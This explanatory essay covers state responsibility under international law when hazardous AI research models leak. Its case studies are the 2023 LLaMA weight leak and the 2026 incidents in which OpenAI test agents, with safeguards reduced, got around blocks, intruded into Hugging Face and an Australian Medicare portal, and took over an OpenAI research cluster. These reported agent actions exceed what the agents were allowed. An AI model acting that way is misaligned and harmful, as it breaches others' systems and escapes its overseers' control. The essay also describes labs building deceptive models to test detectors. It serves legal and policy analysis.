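# State responsibility when hazardous AI research models leak from permitted facilities

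## What can leak, and when a state answers for it

The law of state responsibility determines when a state must answer to other states for breaking an international obligation, and what it then owes them. Artificial intelligence could soon raise a new kind of case. Some laboratories study the dangers of AI by keeping models that would be dangerous in other hands. If an international agreement restricted such models but let licensed laboratories hold them, each licensing government would in effect be vouching to the others for what happened inside those laboratories. A leaked copy could do harm in any country, and the governments affected would ask why nobody had warned them, whether the licensing state had broken the agreement, and who would pay for the damage. No such agreement is in force, so no court has faced the question. The nearest precedents come from germ laboratories, bomb tests,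 reactors and satellites, and from two recent episodes in AI.

### Dangerous models and the places that might hold them

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file and enough computer chips can then run the model without asking its maker. The file is small for something so expensive to produce. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. An office connection of one gigabit per second could send it out of the building in about twenty minutes.

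Companies that sell access to a model often keep the weights on machines they control. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and can cut off customers who misuse it. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters or the risk of being cut off, and can usually train it to stop refusing.

Safety laboratories may have good reason to keep models more dangerous than any sold commercially. To find out whether a test can detect a deceptive model, researchers need one they know is deceptive, so they train a model to hide its aims and count how often the test exposes it. Other researchers remove a model's safeguards to measure the most harm it could do, for instance how close it could bring a novice to a working cyberattack. A hazardous research model is one kept for study even though its release would be dangerous, much as vaccine researchers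 keep live virus.

A permitted facility would be a site that a state has licensed, under an international agreement, to hold such models. Similarly, two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the remaining stocks of smallpox virus with the World Health Organization's approval. For AI, such arrangements have only been proposed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research, but they conceded that the political will for it does not yet exist. Anyone drafting a ban on dangerous research has to decide whether safety researchers may keep dangerous models, and licensing a few sites is the obvious compromise.

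Diplomacy is at an earlier stage than that. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was speaking at a summit in Barbados, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the summit's formal call asked states only to "begin discussions" on matters such as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The list did not include licensed laboratories or compensation between states. Guterres did ask for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which is at least a first step towards a duty to report.

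Guterres also wanted accountability for harm, but from companies. The next day he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because their makers were held to account, and that AI needed the same standard, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). State responsibility, by contrast, governs claims between governments, and a company is relevant only through what its government did or failed to do about it.

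### How leaked weights differ from an escaped germ

A leak here means that a copy of a model's weights has left authorised custody, whether through theft, unauthorised copying or accidental publication. Comparing leaked weights to a germ or a radioactive source is useful but inaccurate in several ways.

A model can leak without the laboratory noticing, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas a missing vial of virus or capsule of caesium would be discovered at the next stock-taking. The only trace may be a line in a network log, and a thief who could edit the log might not leave even that. The laboratory might believe for months that its model is safe, and a state with a duty to report leaks could well learn of one from the victims.

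Time also reduces the danger from a leaked model less than it does for radioactive or biological leaks. Radioactive caesium loses half its strength about every thirty years, and an outbreak ends when quarantine or immunity leaves the germ without new hosts. A copied file runs as well after ten years as it did on the first day. Each holder can make more copies at almost no cost, and no inspection could establish that none remained. The advantage the model gives its holders does fade, because an old leaked model adds little once public models can do the same things and defenders have adapted to them.

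A leaked model also spreads differently from fallout, which reaches neighbouring states first. Once the file is posted online, people in every connected country can download it within the hour, so no one can list the affected states in advance.

Leaked model weights are in one respect a milder hazard than escaped germs or caesium, because they do nothing until somebody runs them. There will often be an interval between the leak and the harm, and a warning during that time is very useful, since hospitals and banks can patch their systems and watch for particular methods of attack. But the need for someone to run the model also complicates any later claim against the licensing state. Criminals or foreign agencies will cause most of the damage, and the state will point to their choices when asked to pay compensation.

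A leak is different from an agent intrusion. Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In an agent intrusion, a model still running inside a facility acts on outside computers without permission. At the Barbados summit, an interviewer asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether an AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models. Mottley said yes to both, allAfrica reported. In such an intrusion the weights stay in the facility, so the laboratory can stop it by shutting the model down, and its logs may show what the agent did. After a leak, nobody can stop the model this way. If an agent copies its own weights to an outside machine, the event is also a leak, however it began.

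### The 2001 Articles

The rules on when a state must answer for events like these are not specific to any technology. They are set out in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the 2001 Articles. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explained the text paragraph by paragraph in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as an accurate record of customary law, which binds states through their own settled practice.

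The Articles contain only what lawyers call secondary rules, which set out what follows when a state breaks a duty. The duties themselves are called primary rules, and an AI agreement would have to supply them. Under Article 13, the agreement would also have to bind the state at the time of the leak, so a leak before the agreement took effect could not breach it. A state affected by such a leak would have to rely on the general duties that all states owe one another, such as the one Albania broke in the Corfu Channel case, when it knew or must have known of mines in its waters and warned nobody.

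Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, including a failure to act, breaches one of its international obligations. Damage and bad intent are not general requirements, though they may matter under a particular obligation. If a state had an international obligation to inspect every permitted facility twice a year and skipped an inspection, it would be in breach even if nothing had leaked. It could not defend itself by showing that everyone had complied with national law, because under Article 3 only international law determines whether an act is wrongful.

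### Whose conduct counts as the state's

Article 4 of the Articles treats the conduct of state organs, including ministries, courts, police and local authorities, as the conduct of the state. If a defence ministry ran the permitted facility itself, what its staff did on the job would therefore be the state's own conduct. Under Article 7, this would hold even if they exceeded their authority or ignored instructions. A government scientist who uploads the weights to the wrong server in the course of work acts for the state. Smuggling them out to sell looks much more like private theft, and the International Law Commission accepted that an official's conduct can be so far removed from official functions that it counts as private. The answer would depend on the facts, in particular on whether the scientist was using official authority to get at the file.

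A permitted facility might well be private, since private companies build many of the most capable models. Private conduct is not generally attributed to the state, but Article 5 makes an exception for bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers, whose conduct is attributed to the state when it polices the trains but not when it sells tickets. Holding hazardous models under a licence is more like selling tickets. The licence permits an activity subject to conditions, and the commentary states explicitly that permission under general regulation is not enough. If the law also gave the laboratory a public function, such as inspecting other laboratories or deciding who may hold weights, the state would answer only for the conduct that belonged to that function.

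Article 8 covers private parties who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice read the test strictly in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed and supported the contra rebels, but the Court did not attribute all their conduct to it because it found no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, a government could fund a laboratory's research, and even commission the deceptive model, without the laboratory's careless storage counting as the government's act. Under the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private persons also does not generally assume the risk that the instructions will be carried out unlawfully. But if the government ordered the laboratory to keep the weights on a particular insecure server,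 storing them there could count as the government's act.

The last route is Article 11, under which a state can adopt private conduct as its own after the event. Iran did so in 1979, when its leaders approved militants' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran and decided to prolong it. Approving conduct or admitting that it happened is not enough, so a government that confirmed a leak and expressed regret would not have adopted the laboratory's conduct. This matters for reporting, because states would have a reason to keep quiet about leaks if they feared that confirming one amounted to adoption.

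The licensing state can still be responsible when a model leaks from a private facility. In the embassy case, Iran was responsible for failing to protect the building even before it adopted the occupation. Although the militants were still acting privately, the authorities' inaction was the state's own conduct. A claim over a leak would likewise concern the regulator, which is an organ of the state under Article 4, and whether it set adequate security rules, inspected the site, and acted when something looked wrong. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* makes a related argument that states can incur responsibility while a military system is still in development if they fail to ensure that it complies with their obligations. Boutin regards much of the reasoning as relevant to civilian AI as well. It fits hazardous research models closely,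 since they are never supposed to be deployed.

States could also adopt a stricter rule in an AI agreement, under which whatever a permitted facility does counts as the conduct of the licensing state. Article 55 allows special rules to displace the general ones, and according to the commentary, a state may undertake to answer for persons whose conduct would not otherwise be its own. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the theft would be the act of the state that sent it. That would not excuse a licensing state that had failed to secure the weights, because two states can each bear responsibility for their part in the same loss.

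### Care, results and the consequences of a breach

Once the conduct is attributed to the state, its responsibility depends on how the duty is worded. A state breaches a duty of due diligence if it fails to take the care that can be expected of it, but it breaches an obligation of result whenever the forbidden outcome occurs, however careful it was. The International Law Commission observed that duties to prevent an event are usually duties of due diligence, which require the state to take all reasonable or necessary measures but not to guarantee that the event will not happen. A state breaches such a duty only if the event occurs, which is a good reason to make inspections and security standards separate obligations.

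The contrast is less sharp in practice. In *Colozza v. Italy*, a case about a man convicted in his absence, the European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result but still examined what more Italy could have done. Even under a strict obligation of result, Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance materially impossible. A state that licensed a store of dangerous models could hardly call an attempt to steal them unforeseen, and the excuse is unavailable to a state that assumed the risk. When courts judge due diligence, they consider the state's conduct and the circumstances together.

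A breach has consequences whether or not anyone sues. Under Article 30 the state must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing and, where circumstances call for it, give assurances that it will not happen again. Article 31 adds full reparation for the injury, in three possible forms:

- restitution, which restores the situation that existed before, unless that is materially impossible or out of all proportion;
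- compensation for damage that can be assessed in money;
- satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology, for whatever the other two cannot make good.

Leaked weights fit this scheme badly. Restitution would mean getting every copy back. Requiring the state to stop the breach may also achieve nothing, because the breach may have ended with the leak. In a footnote on duties to keep information from being published, the Commission remarked that after publication "the whole point of the obligation is defeated", so the breach need not be a continuing one. Similarly, a duty only to keep weights inside the facility would end when they leaked. If the agreement also required the state to help contain the copies and warn others, that duty would continue, and so could a breach of it. The main remedy left is compensation, together with guarantees about the facility's future.

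If the responsible state refuses to do what it owes, an injured state may take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards that state to get it to comply. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force. The injured state must first call on the other to comply, then give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights without waiting. Where a duty protects the common interest of a group of states, Article 48 allows any of them, even one that has suffered no damage, to demand that the breach stop and not recur, and to demand reparation on behalf of the injured. This could matter a good deal with leaked weights, because far more states will be at risk than can prove a loss.

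### Paying without a breach

The 2001 Articles apply only when a state has committed a wrong. States can also agree to pay for damage from a lawful but dangerous activity. This liability without breach lies outside the Articles and needs its own rule, normally in a treaty.

The rules can lead to very different outcomes in the same case. For example, state A licenses a private laboratory. A thief exploits a software flaw that nobody knew about and copies a model that has no safeguards. A criminal gang then uses the model to disable hospitals in state B, at a cost of 40 million dollars. A's regulator had set strict rules and carried out every inspection. Under a duty of due diligence, A is not in breach and owes B nothing for the hospitals. Under an obligation of result, A is in breach and owes full reparation. Under liability without breach, A pays the 40 million, or as much of it as the agreement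 allows, without any finding that it broke an obligation. The table also covers a version in which A's regulator had skipped the inspections that would have found the flaw.

| What the agreement lays down | A was careful | A skipped the inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Accident; B bears the loss | Breach; A owes reparation |
| Obligation of result | Breach; A owes reparation | Breach; A owes reparation |
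| Liability without breach | A pays; no breach | A pays; a breach only if the agreement also required the inspections |

An agreement can combine these rules, for instance by pairing a duty of care with a fund that pays whether or not anyone was careless. A state that is liable without a breach can still come under the Articles later. If A owed the 40 million under the agreement and refused to pay, the refusal would itself be a breach. B could then demand reparation and, if A still refused, take countermeasures.

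## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023

In the first of the two AI cases, somebody posted the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models from Facebook's owner, Meta, online in March 2023. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not hold the model under a state licence or an international agreement, but for about a week before the leak it had restricted who could have a copy.

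### From restricted release to open download

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Its main attraction was its strong performance for its size. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests, though it was less than a tenth of the size, and could run on a single graphics chip.

Meta gave approved applicants copies of the weights to keep on their own machines. It said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would decide case by case whether to grant access to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry "around the world". Applicants had to accept a noncommercial research licence, which Meta said was meant to prevent misuse.

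On 3 March a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the weights. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to switch off. According to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, Meta refused to tell reporters whether the files were genuine or where they came from. But an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared them with the official release and found that they matched. In a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Meta conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy.

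Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), began downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. One of the first files to arrive contained a working link to Meta's own servers, apparently the one Meta had sent to whoever leaked the model. Presser published the link. Meta disabled it within two hours, but Presser's script had already downloaded all four models, about 235 gigabytes in total, in 98 minutes. Ninety minutes after Meta disabled the link, all the weights were on a commercial storage service that charged nothing for downloads.

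Meta was sending copyright takedown requests by the following week, and on 21 March Meta (2023) complained to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about Presser's page. GitHub removed the page. Ten days later a *DMCA Counter Notification* (2023), a formal objection under American copyright law, argued that nobody could hold copyright in LLaMA, in part because Meta had trained it on public data. The page had held a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so removing it deleted no copies of them, and the torrent was still running.

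By then people were already building on the model. Many users thought LLaMA was poor until Presser found and corrected bad sampling settings in Meta's code. Alpaca, a version that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions, appeared about two weeks after LLaMA, and Vicuna appeared a week later. Simon Willison reproduced a chart, adapted from one by Vicuna's makers, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 graded answers on a scale where ChatGPT scored 100%. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76% and Vicuna 92%. GPT-4's grades are a rough measure, but a leaked Google memo that SemiAnalysis published in May also described "just days between major developments".

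In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and let almost anyone download it and use it commercially. Its policy has since changed more than once. In April 2026 Meta kept a new model, Muse Spark, proprietary (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). In August it resumed publishing weights, starting with a small model, and said its independent directors would now approve the safety criteria for releases (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). In October it published the weights of a much larger model after extra safety training and a check against its own risk framework, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The stronger Muse Wonder, launched three days earlier, remains closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says the company generally does not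 open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

### The senators' letter and the developers' reply

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected the model so lightly that it should have known copies would spread. They added that Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed that risk. They also complained that LLaMA would do things its rivals refused to do. For example, it wrote a note from someone posing as a son in need of money, which ChatGPT had declined to write. The senators accepted that open models help research and competition,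 but thought that a company could correct and control a model much better if it kept the weights to itself.

They asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. The questions included how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading and to track copies and misuse afterwards. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own machines instead of handing it over. An inspector at a permitted facility would ask much the same questions, ideally before a leak. In their letter, they did not accuse Meta of failing to notify anyone, and they cited no duty to do so.

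Other critics had spoken up within days of the leak. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried that as more copies circulated, someone would be more likely to discover a dangerous ability that nobody had yet found in such models.

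Many open-source developers thought the alarm was misplaced. Presser pointed out that people had raised the same alarm about GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and that four years later nobody cared about it. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that a wave of malicious use had long been predicted, but no cases had been documented. After the senators' letter, Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was reproducing LLaMA's training data, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper ways to write spam. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, did not consider the release of such models "an unacceptable risk". Falcon, a better model from the United Arab Emirates, was already publicly available, and Manning doubted that LLaMA's release had made much difference.

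The developers seem to have had the stronger argument about LLaMA itself. The only misuse the senators could cite was automated conversations on a dating app and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong answers. The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model's maker has no record of what people do with it at home. More importantly, the developers' argument depended on LLaMA's modest capabilities, so it would not apply to a model kept under licence because it is dangerous.

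The comparison with a permitted facility is also weakest here. LLaMA was not a hazardous research model. Nobody had trained it to deceive or stripped out its safeguards, and Meta wanted researchers worldwide to have it. A laboratory holding a more dangerous model would presumably guard it better. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often such laboratories would leak or how much harm would follow, though it is more useful for understanding how copies get out and what anyone can do afterwards.

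### How far custody should follow a copy

The weights seem to have left Meta through its normal distribution system, without a break-in. The torrent contained a download link that Meta had issued to one person, so Presser concluded that an approved recipient had leaked the weights. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, described the culprit as an unknown person who had been given access. Someone could instead have stolen the link or lied in an application to get it, and Meta's remark about circumventing the approval process would fit either story. Even then, the files would have left Meta through the same system.

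Mistral, a French AI company, had a similar leak in January 2024. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model with 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model, VentureBeat and The Decoder reported. Mensch did not demand its removal and only suggested that the poster credit Mistral. The company could be relaxed about the leak because it had built the model on top of Llama 2 and had better ones by then.

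If an agreement required each licensing state only to make sure that its permitted facilities were secure, a state in which either of these leaks happened could argue that it had complied, because no one had broken into the developer's building or network. The agreement would therefore also need a rule for copies that leave the facility with permission.

The strictest rule would forbid such copies. Outside researchers would have to visit the facility or send their experiments to run on its machines, much as the senators suggested to Meta. That would have prevented both leaks, at least in the form they took. It would also let the facility decide which outsiders could study its models, which is a problem if some of them want to check the facility's claims. A looser rule would allow transfers only to other permitted facilities, so that a state always supervised each copy. Meta's system was looser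 still, since it relied on initial vetting and a licence that recipients could break.

Transfers across borders make responsibility harder to assign, and Meta's recipients could be in any country. Suppose a laboratory licensed by state A sends a hazardous model to a university in state B, and a student there posts it online. Under the 2001 Articles, the student's act is probably not attributable to either state. State A may be in breach if it allowed the transfer without checking the university, and state B may be in breach if it neglected a duty to supervise the university. But if the agreement covers only permitted facilities, A can argue that the copy had left its facility, and B can argue that it never licensed a facility. To close this gap, the agreement could keep A responsible for the copy until B accepted custody in writing.

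It would also help to know whose copy had leaked. The Center for AI Safety suggested marking each recipient's weights, as film studios mark the preview copies they send to critics. Meta had given recipients personal download links, and Presser thought that it could find the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with its list. This would work only because the leaker had carelessly left the link in, whereas a mark hidden in the weights would not depend on such a mistake. The leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, which did not stop the employee from leaking it, and Mensch did not say in his statement whether the watermark had helped to identify anyone. A licensing state would use a mark mainly as evidence of where custody had failed.

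Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the LLaMA leak would probably damage trust between companies and the academics they share models with, and make future releases harder. If permitted facilities tightened custody after a leak by refusing to share their models, fewer people would study the dangerous ones, which are allowed only so that they can be studied.

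### Notice, takedown and damage

No one was required to notify any state of the LLaMA leak, and the laws that now require some AI developers to report serious incidents came later. The leak became known anyway because the leaker announced it on a public message board. It might have stayed secret if the leaker had sold the weights quietly. Governments could not learn from Meta whether the files were genuine and had to rely on an engineer who had checked them privately.

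An early notice could also have been misleading. Bad settings made the model look weak in the first days, but within a month people had retrained it into something that seemed close to ChatGPT. Biderman had expected hardware to be the main constraint, but shawwn's page quoted a user who was already running a compressed version of the largest model on one rented chip for $1.50 an hour. A state that reported a leak would have to update its warning as outsiders learned what they could do with the model.

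Meta reacted fairly fast but did little to contain the leak. It cut off the link within two hours, and Presser replaced it in less time than that. Copyright was a weak tool because it was unclear whether anyone could own the weights, and a takedown notice works only if the website complies. A government could avoid the ownership question by banning possession of a hazardous model. A ban would deter casual downloaders and respectable websites, but it would not recover the copies that criminals or foreign agencies already had.

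The damage from the leak is hard to assess, mostly because Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. A leak causes only the harm that would not have happened without it. After that release, a fraudster who wanted a model of this kind could download one legitimately, so the leak can have made a large difference only for about four and a half months, and Falcon was available for part of that time. Some of what people built in those months did not depend on the leak either. For example, the Stanford team behind Alpaca had obtained LLaMA from Meta under the research licence, according to VentureBeat.

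The developer of a hazardous research model would be unlikely to give away a successor a few months later, so an affected state could more easily show that the leak made a difference. Once public models matched the leaked one, though, the licensing state would argue that criminals no longer needed it. Proving damage would therefore depend a good deal on when the harm occurred.

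## OpenAI's research agents and the Australian government in 2026

The second AI case involved intrusions by AI agents rather than a leak. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got into computers belonging to the Australian government and to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without permission. Nobody reported that any weights had left OpenAI. Unlike in the LLaMA leak, a laboratory in one country had to tell another country's government what its model had done there. Australia later published the emails, which date most of the steps to the day and some to the minute.

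### The intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare

The Hugging Face intrusion happened second but became public first. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced, when they left their test environment and went to Hugging Face's servers for the test answers. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no tampering with the public models it hosts. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious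 intent.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the timeline. The agents first got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face therefore learned who was behind the intrusion ten days after it began, but only one day after OpenAI did.

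The Australian intrusion had taken place on 18 June, more than three weeks earlier. OpenAI's research team had set an internal model to search the internet for information on public spending on medicines. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in his *Press conference* (2026) that the agent ran into repeated blocks and found a way around them. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

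The direct harm was small. The website held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs it, that the model had read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor".

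Marles was more worried that nobody had asked the agent to access the data. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that he compared the data to something behind a fence that was not very high, and said the agent had climbed the fence on its own initiative. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems only in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the model had reached four Australian government systems in all.

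### Eighty-three days to Canberra

The intrusion began between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The table uses Australian dates. Bot Mutiny gives OpenAI's delay as 84 days, which is a day too long because it counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
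|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 88 |
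| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator know | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

For up to 54 of the 83 days before the email, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out only because the Hugging Face intrusion led it to review what Information Age says were "billions" of earlier training and evaluation runs. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it meant to give the agencies a detailed account when it finished its investigation. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

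Hugging Face had waited one day for the same kind of information, probably in part because it had already caught the intruder and gone public. OpenAI could hardly have kept its own role quiet for long after that. Nobody in Australia had noticed anything, which makes it look worse that OpenAI took longest to inform Australia. In OpenAI's favour, Australia might never have learned of the intrusion if the company had kept silent, and no law seems to have required it to disclose what had happened.

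Australia was responsible for most of the next 14 days of delay. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where members of the public can send security tips. It arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and staff who checked the inbox once a day found it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. After the weekend they checked that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first message, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing that day. In the meantime,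 government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the intrusion before they were ready to.

Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that emailing a public mailbox was unacceptable. Both criticisms were fair, although the use of the mailbox would have mattered less if someone had been monitoring it. Marles said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned the matter when they met earlier in September.

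### Quarantine, further notices and other companies

OpenAI could stop the model because the weights had stayed under its control. By 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion and cut off researchers' access to it. OpenAI said it had never intended to release this model to the public.

The events still came closer to a leak than the Medicare case alone suggests, because in July the agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no copying of weights, but it tightened access to them afterwards. An agent that can take over its developer's computers might be able to reach its own weights in another incident.

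OpenAI notified the owners of other affected services as its review found more cases. By late July it had found that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face intrusion, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. It promised to keep notifying the owners directly. The same review later led to the email to Services Australia. By the end of September OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with American government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, though it found no sign of a compromise there. On the day of that disclosure, the research laboratory Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. These cases appear in ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

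Three of OpenAI's competitors made similar disclosures. Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Irregular, a security startup, was running the tests for both Meta and Google. Each company decides whom to tell about the intrusions it finds, so the public count is probably a poor guide to how often agents escape.

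Outsiders also did not fully check the cases that became public. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Medicare intrusion was already more than two weeks old by then.

### Australia's complaint went to the company

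Prime Minister Albanese complained to Altman while both were in New York for the UN General Assembly. Australia does not appear to have raised the matter publicly with the United States government, and neither government has announced any private discussion of it. Nobody seems to have accused the United States of breaching an obligation.

A claim against the United States would have been weak. OpenAI is a private company doing its own research, so its conduct is not attributable to the United States under the 2001 Articles. No treaty obliged the United States to license or inspect OpenAI's experiments. Australia could have invoked the general duty to warn from the Corfu Channel case, but it would have had to show that American officials knew, or must have known, of the intrusion. OpenAI itself seems to have discovered the intrusion only in August, long after it had ended.

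Australia also had little to claim. It had spent money on an investigation and on moving the data, and it had suffered the indignity of unauthorised access to a government system. Between states, the usual remedy for that indignity would be satisfaction, and OpenAI offered something similar on its own behalf. It apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. It also said it would set up an Australian task force to help prevent further incidents, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

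Australia turned to its own law instead. Albanese set up a taskforce of government agencies to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence that the police should investigate. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 resulting recommendations but withheld the full report, and Albanese cited national security as the reason. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government had promised a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cyber incidents. One recommendation was for a new offence covering companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

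The third recommendation asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Some press reports made the plan for compulsory reporting sound firmer than this. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the document creates no new duty and sets no starting date. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

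Even a strict Australian law would reach only some laboratories. It could put pressure on OpenAI, which wants to keep its Australian customers, but a laboratory with no Australian business could ignore it, and one owned by a foreign government would probably claim immunity. Australian inspectors would also have no right to enter a laboratory in California. Each country that wanted to be told about intrusions would have to pass a similar law, so a company whose agents had reached computers in thirty countries might have to file thirty different reports.

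### The American response

American authorities acted after the Hugging Face intrusion but treated it as a domestic matter. On 23 July, members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the intrusion as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

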